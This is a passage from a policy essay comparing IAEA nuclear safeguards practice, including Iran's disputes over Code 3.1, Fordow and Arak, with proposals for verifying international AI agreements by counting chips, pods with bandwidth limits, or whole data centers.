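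The amended regulations took effect on July 10, 2026. For design changes that do not amount to repurposing, operators now have 23 days after completing the work to inform ONR, down from 30. The government had proposed 15. As the minister explained in Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), the UK must inform the IAEA within 30 days, so an operator using the full 30 days under the old rules could have left ONR no time to check the information.

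The narrower definition reduces paperwork but delays notice of some important changes. A fabrication plant could double its capacity, or an enrichment plant could start making highly enriched uranium, without becoming a different type of facility. The early draft would have required advance notice of both changes. Under the definition the government adopted, the operator could report them after completing the work, although ONR encourages operators to share new designs as soon as they are available. ONR's guidance still refers in places to a change of "type or purpose", which might cover more cases.

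The delay matters less in the UK, which already has nuclear weapons, than it would in a state that has promised not to acquire them. INFCIRC/153 requires such states to report relevant modifications early enough for the IAEA to adapt its safeguards. An agreement on AI would also have to define which changes must be reported, and a definition based on the type of building would not cover a data center that switched from serving customers to training a new model.

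### Shutdown and essential equipment

Inspectors continue to visit a plant after it stops operating. ONR distinguishes a shut-down facility, which still holds nuclear material and could restart fairly quickly, from a closed-down facility, which has had its material removed but could still be started again. A closed-down facility may have no material left to balance, so inspectors rely mainly on checking the equipment.

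Inspectors keep an essential equipment list for each facility, covering the systems and structures it needs for its declared operation. At a reactor, the list might include the vessel, the control rod drives, the main coolant pumps and the refueling machine. Inspectors monitor these items during the facility's life and check during decommissioning that workers have removed them or made them unusable. They can then judge how much time and money it would take to restart the facility.

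Iran disabled such equipment at its heavy-water reactor at Arak, which was originally designed to produce 40 megawatts, the same output as in the plutonium calculation above. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran removed the vessel that would have held the fuel and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA verified the work in January 2016. The building remained, but Iran would have needed a new vessel to complete the reactor to its original design.

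Once a facility counts as "decommissioned for safeguards purposes", regular design checks end. If the state has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can still request access to confirm that nobody has put the facility back into use.

### Iran and Code 3.1

Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in February 2003. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed further sanctions, it announced that it would suspend the modified code and return to the 1976 version. It applied the modified code again from January 2016 under the nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021 after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions.

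Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified code. The IAEA replied that a state can't change its subsidiary arrangements alone, because its safeguards agreement requires both parties to consent. The IAEA's position seems stronger on whether the code still applied, but the consequences of ignoring the code are less clear. In March 2009, the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements, but that it was difficult to conclude that this alone breached the safeguards agreement. The Board has since taken a firmer line in a resolution that described the modified code as a legal obligation and stressed that Iran's agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended" (IAEA, 2026).

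The dispute soon affected the reactor at Arak, then under construction. From late 2008 until August 2009, Iran refused the IAEA's requests to verify the reactor's design, arguing that the information was not yet due under the 1976 code. Meanwhile, builders finished the roof over the reactor, and satellite images no longer showed the work inside. The IAEA maintained that its right to verify the design did not depend on how far construction had progressed, but its inspectors still had to wait for Iran to grant access.

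In a more serious case, Iran informed the IAEA on September 21, 2009, that it was building a second enrichment plant, located inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their governments had known about it. Iran said it had decided to build there in the second half of 2007, after suspending the modified code. The IAEA had information that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted that the modified code applied. If so, Iran declared the plant late even by its own account of its obligations.

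Inspectors first visited Fordow in late October 2009. They found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and confirmed that it matched the design information Iran had just supplied. A month and a half earlier, Iran had not yet declared the plant, and inspectors could have verified every other plant in the country without learning that Fordow existed. States discovered it through intelligence work.

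### The changed centrifuge connections at Fordow

Centrifuges work in cascades, which are groups of machines connected by pipes so that each stage enriches the uranium a little further. An operator can enrich uranium to a higher level with the same machines by changing the connections between cascades, and counting the centrifuges would not reveal the change.

On January 21, 2023, IAEA inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant found an undeclared change in how two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced Iranian model, were connected. The cascades were enriching uranium to as much as 60 percent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Report Chides Iran for Undeclared Change to Fordow Uranium Enrichment Set-up* quotes the IAEA's finding that the connection was "substantially different from the mode of operation declared by Iran". The IAEA said that Iran should have reported the change in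 advance and that failing to do so undermined the agency's ability to adjust safeguards at the plant. Iran's atomic energy organization said that an inspector had made a mistake.

Samples taken at the plant the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent typically used in weapons. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations in the enrichment process, and by May the IAEA had concluded that the available information was not inconsistent with this explanation. The inspectors had therefore established that Iran changed the plant without declaring it, but not that Iran was trying to make weapons-grade uranium. They also relied on frequent access to the centrifuge halls to detect the change. An annual visit with a week's notice might well have missed the altered connections.

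A declared change can be more dangerous than an undeclared one. In December 2024, Iran told the IAEA that it would feed uranium of a higher enrichment into the same pair of cascades. This would raise monthly output of uranium enriched to about 60 percent from roughly 5 kilograms to more than 34 kilograms. The IAEA asked for more frequent inspections, and Iran agreed. The design information let the agency adapt its checks, but the agency had no power to forbid the increase.

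### Access since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the inspection never took place. The United States later joined the attacks, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). CNA (2026), under the same headline, reported that Iran had not shown inspectors the design plans either.

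Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, where tunnels had caused a smaller dispute two decades earlier. *Tunnels at Iran's UCF* (Kerr, 2006) recounts that Iran began digging tunnels near its uranium conversion plant in September 2004 but informed the IAEA only that December, two days before inspectors visited. A senior IAEA official said that Iran should have reported the work earlier. A US State Department official was not worried about secret activity in the tunnels because the IAEA was monitoring the site, but that reassurance holds only while inspectors have access.

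Attempts to restore access to the bombed sites have so far failed. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo to resume cooperation. They would review the safeguards approach for each facility, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. Iran declared the agreement void in November 2025 after the IAEA's Board passed a critical resolution. In a February 2026 letter quoted in PBS' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Another war began on February 28 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

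In November 2026, Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's Board (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

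The old drawings of the bombed plants are now of limited use. Inspectors would need to establish what equipment survived, whether anyone had moved it and which routes into the buildings were still open before they could re-establish a reliable account. The uranium may also no longer be where it was last recorded. PBS reported that, without access, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was.

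## The case for counting individual chips

Like enriched uranium, AI chips are easy to move, since one truck can carry hundreds of them. Some researchers would therefore have an AI agreement count individual chips, wherever they are, and treat buildings as secondary.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the fullest case for counting individual chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects powerful AI built under present conditions to kill everyone and wants governments to halt its development. They assume verifiers face a state willing to spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on evading the rules. For domestic regulation, they think focusing on data centers may be enough.

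### Why chips rather than buildings

Suppose an agreement bans training runs that need 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Verifiers could watch a small number of huge sites if all the chips had to be in one place, but developers are learning to split a training run among distant sites, a technique known as distributed training. Scher and Thiergart consider a run split among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and argue that a state determined to cheat could afford it even if the split made the run 30 percent more expensive.

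Each of those sites would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that some 500 existing data centers had more than 10 megawatts, so a cheating state might not have to build anything. They also expected computing per watt to improve by about 1.6 times a year, so the same computing would need less than 1.5 megawatts after three years. They concluded that a state could probably hide such a site if it had the chips, and that verifiers should concentrate on keeping it from getting unrecorded chips. Verifiers could start with the plants that made the most advanced chips, of which there were fewer than 20.

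The other main argument for counting chips is that they are closer to what an agreement on AI regulates than data centers are. If states had to declare every data center above 5 megawatts, inspectors would face hundreds or thousands of sites, most of them without AI chips and some running classified government networks. They would search each one for AI chips and ask what any they found were doing.

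As evidence, Scher and Thiergart cited a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI. That share has since fallen. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and that use by AI-focused sites will triple by 2030. The trade publication Enlit World puts their 2030 use at 465 terawatt-hours. This implies that they used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, which leaves 68 percent of the total for conventional data centers. By 2030, the two kinds would use nearly equal amounts of electricity.

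The comparison is rough. The agency's growth rates imply that AI-focused sites already had about 25 percent in 2024, so part of the change comes from a difference in definitions. Conventional sites also run some AI. Neither figure is a count of buildings. Because AI sites tend to be very large, most data centers probably still have few or no AI chips, although the argument from electricity is weaker than it was.

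### Counting chips on site

The simpler of Scher and Thiergart's two methods needs no new technology. Each state reports which data centers have AI chips, identifies and counts the chips, and enters their owners and locations in a register. Inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the chips in the register. If a state could move chips out between visits, inspectors would also rely on cameras and controls at the exits.

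Sampling works well here because a chip, like a sealed fuel assembly, is a discrete item. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips declared at a campus are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only 100 are missing, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same confidence. They would also have to check that the chip in the server is the one on the list, since a label is easy to copy.

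The politics are harder, and so is accounting for the chips that already exist. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, there were already millions of AI chips and, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. They suggest moving chips into fewer buildings, where the owners could still use them remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now and a chip register as achievable in the near term, but notes that inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

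### Checking a chip's location remotely

The other method checks a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Repeating the test from several servers narrows the area. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

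Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, consider this method the most promising way to check locations remotely because it is harder to fake than GPS. They recommend combining it with a central chip register. Ansari reports that they estimated a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

This method is vulnerable if someone extracts the chip's key, because another device near the server can then answer while the chip runs in a different country. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a capable state and expected better ones to take at least two years. A faster option would enclose each existing chip with a small secure processor in a tamper-proof case. They estimated one or two years for development and another for production and installation, but workers would need physical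 access to every chip.

Export controls have since given companies a reason to try location checks. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its location tool, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what share of its chips that number represents, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Earlier that month, a US congressman said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet the tracking requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act. Nvidia's industry association had called those requirements "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

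Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check. One of the researchers said in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026), that only physical inspections and timed replies were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did.

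That result is about smuggling, where inspectors usually want to know whether a chip sold to one country has ended up in another. An arms control verifier would be checking on a government, which has far more means to extract keys than a smuggler does. The verifier would also need more precise locations. Voltgrid News reports CSET's estimate that timed replies are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. They could support a national total but could not assign a chip to a particular building.

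### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chip-based approach as treaty text. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, and supervise runs above 10²². No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

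The draft weights chips by performance in H100-equivalents, much as nuclear safeguards weight materials in effective kilograms. Article II defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. One server with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips would exceed the limit, because each does more than twice as much work per second as an H100.

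The limit follows from the training thresholds. At low numerical precision, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 50 percent utilization, 16 of them would reach the supervised level in about a week:

10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

They would need two years to reach the banned level. Larger clusters would reach it much sooner, and the draft's appendix sets its targets for registering clusters accordingly.

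| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Article V is stricter, giving states 120 days to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. The appendix looks more realistic. In it, Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

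Each state would submit a register with the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections of its covered chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a state can report a transfer between two of its own plants after the fact. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Accounting for new chips would begin at the factory, and factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

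The draft also contains many rules about buildings. Inspectors would need to be able to reach each cluster from an international airport within about 12 hours. If a state's chips were in too many places to monitor, it would have to consolidate them. States would try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. Inside the declared facilities, the coalition would use inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to continuously check what the chips were doing. If these methods could not provide enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

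### What a chip register leaves out

A list of 10,000 serial numbers looks the same whether the chips form one training cluster or sit in 1,250 unconnected servers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The draft treaty addresses this by registering network connections and checking how chips are used, but both measures depend on how the chips are arranged at a given site, and that arrangement can change without any chip leaving the building.

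Even the draft's definition of a cluster depends partly on location. Three eight-chip H100 servers count as a covered cluster if they are in the same building, but the definition does not say how far apart they must be to count separately. A campus with several small server rooms would raise the same boundary question that the IAEA faces when it draws a material balance area.

Another gap is that a state, or someone within it, could keep 1,000 H100s in 63 separate groups without any group exceeding the limit. The draft prohibits connecting such groups or using them for banned training, but requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. If someone did bring the 1,000 chips together, a banned run could take 12 days, based on the table above.

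The register would also start with a large error in its opening stock. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 90 sites of 5,000 chips. Nobody knows the true number, and Scher and colleagues put the total smuggled at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

This uncertainty weakens the claim that counting chips would keep inspectors out of sensitive buildings. If a complete register showed that every AI chip was somewhere else, a verifier could infer that a classified data center had none. With hundreds of thousands of chips missing from the register, the verifier would have to take the state's word for it or ask to go in.

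### How much disagreement is left

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, so the title of their appendix, "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", overstates their position. MIRI's *Summary* of their work (2026) also recommends primarily tracking chips, but the low-tech method it describes is for inspectors to visit data centers and count the chips. Similarly, a version of the Chip Security Act quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) accepts periodic on-site audits as an alternative to electronic location checks.

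The remaining dispute is mostly about the total against which verifiers check a state's declaration. Suppose factory and trade records show that a country has acquired 1 million AI chips. Its declared sites have 940,000, and inspectors have certified the destruction of another 20,000:

1,000,000 − 940,000 − 20,000 = 40,000 missing chips

Accounts kept only by site would not show the shortage. With a chip register, the state would have to explain the shortage even if no one had found a secret building.

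This is an advantage over site accounts because it helps verifiers check that a declaration is complete, but it depends on verifiers seeing nearly all production. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging chip industry. If factories there or elsewhere made chips outside the system, the figure of 1 million would be too low and the 40,000 would understate how many chips were missing. Verifiers would then still have to look for undeclared data centers.

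## The case for counting racks and pods

Some researchers would count pods instead of chips, because a list of chips does not show which ones work together. A state would then declare both how many chips it has and how they are connected.

### Why the pod is a natural unit

Harack and colleagues argue that pods match the scale of AI computations. Even a medium-sized model now needs more than one chip to train or to run quickly, so a check on one chip covers only part of a computation. A pod can often hold a whole model, so it can produce evidence about what an agreement might regulate, such as a training step or an answer to a user. Developers design pods around their models, but they also plan their work around the pods they can buy. Nvidia's 72-chip rack, for example, gives them a reason to work in units of 72.

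Chip makers make the same distinction. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) separates "scale-up" links, which join chips into one computing resource, from the "scale-out" network that connects racks. A verifier who set the boundary where the scale-up links end would be using a division that already exists in the hardware.

Monitoring is also more practical at the pod level. Chips inside a pod may exchange so much data that Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to record everything, so they would monitor what enters and leaves the pod instead. A monitor at the edge of the whole site would miss too much. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that traffic between machines can stay on the lower levels of a site's network and never reach a monitor higher up. Two pods in the same hall could train a model together without sending any training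 traffic through the site's uplink.

A campus with 100,000 chips in 72-chip racks would have about 1,389 pods. For each pod, the operator might declare the type and number of chips, the memory and every outside connection. Harack and colleagues suggest that a specialized gateway machine could handle each pod's traffic, so the verifier would monitor 1,389 gateways instead of 100,000 chips. This would also work for the millions of chips already in use that have no security features of their own, because the verifier would need to trust only the gateway and the enclosure around the pod.

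Harack and colleagues think states may want overlapping evidence from chips, pods and whole data centers, so that a cheater would have to deceive several systems at once. They do not want pods to replace the other units.

### Enclosures and repairs

Pods work as accounting units only if their contents stay the same between inspections. Inspectors would first examine the hardware, and sensors or seals would then show whether anyone had opened the enclosure. Harack and colleagues also suggest leaving at least a few feet between a pod and other equipment, which would make it harder for a nearby device to pick up stray signals from the chips.

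Harack and colleagues' main worry about pods is repairs, because AI chips often fail. A pod might be able to prove that a dead chip was switched off and continue without it, but operators will usually want to replace the chip quickly, and they also adjust and update their hardware. Anyone who opens the pod could change its connections, so an inspector might have to watch. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of these inspections to further research, but it could be substantial. If one chip in 20 needed attention each year, a campus with 100,000 chips would have about 14 repairs a day.

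Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at reactors where operators can replace single fuel rods. Operators rarely need to do this, but data center technicians routinely replace parts.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two other difficulties with sealed enclosures. The enclosures have to let out a lot of heat without creating a gap an intruder could use. False alarms could also interrupt training, especially if the enclosure responds to tampering by erasing keys or disabling chips. Even if each rack had only one false alarm every ten years, the campus in the example would have one every two or three days.

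Harack and colleagues also describe using enclosures for military computing, which is more speculative. Inspectors would check one or more pods inside a shipping container, and the state could then move the container to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its chips were being used within the rules. The verifier could therefore account for each container without knowing where it was. Failed chips would have to stay in place until the container returned to an inspection site, so the state would need spare capacity.

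### The fixed set

The idea of limiting the connections between groups of chips comes from Kulp and colleagues, who called it a "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper. They were looking for technical features that could exempt AI chips from US export controls. A chip in a fixed set can communicate at high speed only with a specific, limited group of other chips. A buyer can use each group but can't efficiently combine many groups for very large training runs.

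Kulp and colleagues proposed building the restriction into new chips. Scher and Thiergart proposed imposing it with network equipment instead, so that it could also apply to chips already in use. In their example, a pod of 128 chips has fast internal links, but its connection to the outside carries only 1 megabit per second. A physical switch would select either this slow connection or a normal one of around 400,000 megabits per second. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch without seeing the operator's models, code or data.

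The pod has to be large enough to serve users efficiently, but a larger pod also allows more training inside it. Scher and Thiergart chose a pod size of 128 because Meta used groups of that size for most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Network equipment is easier to install than new chips, but also easier to change back. Harack and colleagues conclude that verifiers would have to monitor the configuration comprehensively. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this flexibility, since states could lift the restriction if large training runs became safe, but they acknowledge that a government could also abandon it quickly. They also worry that a pod could join a training run over a hidden radio link, since a connection of 500 Mb/s, similar to a 5G phone's, could be enough. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday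 cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

A bandwidth limit depends only on the amount of traffic, whereas network taps, such as the device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), capture the traffic itself for later checks.

### Why training needs more traffic than inference

In a large training run, developers usually put copies of the model on many pods. Each copy processes different data and calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's parameters. The pods then combine their gradients, so that every copy gets the same adjustment, and start the next step. Inference does not require this exchange, because each copy can answer a user independently of the others. The pod only has to receive the request and send back the answer.

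Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. With 2 bytes for each parameter's gradient, a full set comes to:

671 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes

Each copy sends and receives this amount at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average traffic is:

2 × 1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

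For inference, they assume that each chip processes 10,000 tokens a second. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and each takes about 2 bytes to send. A pod of 72 chips therefore needs:

10,000 × 72 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Sarbakysh and Moskvin round these results to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, which differ by a factor of 100,000. A pod whose connection carried only 10⁶ bytes per second (1 MB/s) would take more than 15 days to send the gradients from a single 10-second step.

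Scher and Thiergart calculated an even larger gap for Llama 3.1 405B, with 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way for training and 85 KB/s for inference, a factor of 1.5 million. Their training estimate is almost the same as the 134 GB/s each way for DeepSeek-R1. The gap is larger because they assumed only about 300 tokens per second per chip for inference.

The traffic that inference needs therefore depends heavily on the chips and software. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s would allow less than a tenth of the traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect from a modern 72-chip pod. Unless verifiers raised the limit as inference became faster, they would slow permitted work as well.

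### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on real hardware, under Scher's supervision in a research program. They rented two Microsoft Azure servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and linked them with 100-gigabit Ethernet. Software on each server reported its network traffic every 15 seconds.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a smaller model, Mixtral 3.7B. For inference, they used other models to generate text, images and five-second videos. They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work separately for many steps before combining their results.

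| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 GB/s on average in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |
| DiLoCo training | Usually none, with peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s |

They proposed a threshold of 1 MB/s, which could trigger an alarm or serve as a hard limit enforced by network equipment. The ordinary training run compared with DiLoCo moved more than 10 terabytes between the servers, which would take about 116 days at 1 MB/s. DiLoCo reduced the total to about 100 gigabytes, or 28 hours. The alarm rule still caught the DiLoCo run because of its large bursts, but training methods that need less communication generally make the limit less effective.

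The experiment confirms that training and inference can produce very different traffic, but four chips are too few to show whether the difference holds in a large data center. The models were small enough to fit on one or two chips, while companies often spread a large model over dozens, with several kinds of traffic between them. The servers also lacked the fast internal links of a real pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not observe real customer traffic or test the experimental runs that take up much of AI companies' computing.

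Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test the system against a serious cheater. They describe their version as "trivially spoofable" because the operator controlled both the monitoring software and the machines it ran on. The software monitored only the channels they were using, and short bursts could fall between the 15-second samples. To catch repeated bursts, they added a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. They estimate that engineers could deploy such software in a couple of person-weeks. A company could use it to demonstrate good faith, but a rival government would need secure equipment and physical inspections.

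### Where to set the limit

The three proposals for bandwidth limits differ widely, even after adjusting for the number of chips.

| Proposal | Chips behind each connection | Limit each way | Limit per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 KB/s | About 1 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 in the test | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | About 1.7 MB/s |

Images are one reason a strict limit is difficult. In the experiment, traffic peaked at 700 KB/s with one image request every two seconds, which suggests about 1.4 MB per image. At that rate, the servers would have sent 2.5 GB in an hour and triggered the second alarm. A pod producing ten such images a second would need about 14 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a large training run using efficient distributed methods might need only 13 MB/s per pod, so a single limit could not allow the images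 and also block the training.

Compressing the images would help. Verifiers could also set separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A pod that generates images sends large files but receives short text requests, while a pod that takes part in training has to send and receive large amounts of data. An operator who wanted to switch a pod from text to images would then need the verifier's approval.

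Loading a model is another exception. Traffic rose above 1 MB/s when Sarbakysh and Moskvin loaded models for inference, and loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days at Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit. Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models from a server that the verifier trusts, after checking that the agreement permits them. The data would move only into the pod, so the exception would not have to allow fast traffic out.

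Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit 1,000 times looser than Scher and Thiergart's. The company would give each 72-chip rack only enough memory to run the largest permitted model, which in its example has about 6 trillion parameters. Training a model ten times larger would require about 60 times as much memory as one pod has, so the operator would have to split the model among dozens of pods that constantly exchange data over slow connections. A router would also assign incoming requests to pods at random, making it difficult for one pod to send data to another.

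Lucid Computing estimates that these restrictions would multiply the chip time for such a training run by at least 350. This figure comes from an AI-generated analysis, and the company has not yet built or tested the system. The system would also restrict developers more than a bandwidth limit alone. Their models could still search the web or run code, but only through software outside the pod. Engineers could no longer fine-tune models or debug them interactively inside the pod.

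### What a pod can do within the limit

A limit on outside connections does not restrict training within a pod. Nvidia's 72-chip rack is equivalent to at least 144 H100s, so, under the assumptions of MIRI's draft treaty, it could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 81 days without communicating with any other pod. A run 100 times larger would take the same rack about 22 years. Pod limits are therefore much better suited to an agreement on the largest training runs than to one with a threshold as low as the draft treaty's.

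Smaller pods would slow this training, but they would also make it harder to run large models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not fit on a server with eight H100s at its usual numerical precision. Scher and Thiergart note that an agreement could use very small pods to prevent states from running large models efficiently.

The limits also rest on the assumption that training mostly consists of pods exchanging gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the computing. Developers can also use one model to write training data for another. Pods could do much of this work without exceeding the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether the limit would prevent large gains in capability from reinforcement learning. Traffic volume also can't show whether a pod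 is running a permitted or forbidden model.

Verifiers would still need chip records to find out whether a state had undeclared pods. They would also need access to the rooms around declared pods, since an operator could get around the limit by running a second cable between two racks.

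## The case for counting whole data centers and campuses

Inspectors would enter data centers to count chips under a chip register, or to look for extra cables under a pod limit. Some people would instead make the site itself the accounting unit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight earlier works on AI agreements, seven of which propose on-site inspectors. Verifiers would therefore probably have people at the largest sites whichever unit an agreement used.

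### Few, visible and hard to move

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists 96 large AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity. The five with the most computing capacity, all in the United States, together have chips equivalent to nearly 4.4 million H100s. One team of inspectors could visit all five in a couple of weeks.

When Epoch AI launched its database, the 13 large US sites in it had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or one in six, so many AI chips were elsewhere. Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so these five companies could supply declarations for most of it.

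Outsiders can often find large sites without the owner's help. Epoch AI does this using news reports, satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could help verify future AI agreements. Open sources work less well in China. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of Epoch AI's database were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of public information.

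An operator hiding a campus like Microsoft's Fairwater in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would have to conceal three buildings on 315 acres, with 120 miles of medium-voltage cable and more than 72 miles of piping (Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*). About 10,000 construction workers helped build Fairwater, and 550 people now work there full-time (WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026)). Trucks could remove the chips within weeks, but the substation, chillers and pipes would remain.

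Large sites also need fewer inspectors for the same number of chips. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and each person works about 1,800 of them. A campus with 100,000 chips and two guarded entrances would need about ten people. If the state spread the same chips over 20 sites with one entrance each, the verifier would need nearly 100.

### Proving what equipment a data center holds

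Harack and colleagues argue that an operator already has "ample tools" to prove that a data center contains particular hardware, arranged in a particular way, and nothing else. Most of the work comes early, when inspectors check that the building matches its design, then identify the hardware and check its configuration and connections. Baker and colleagues list the IAEA's design information verification among the possible measures for AI data centers, along with tamper-evident cameras.

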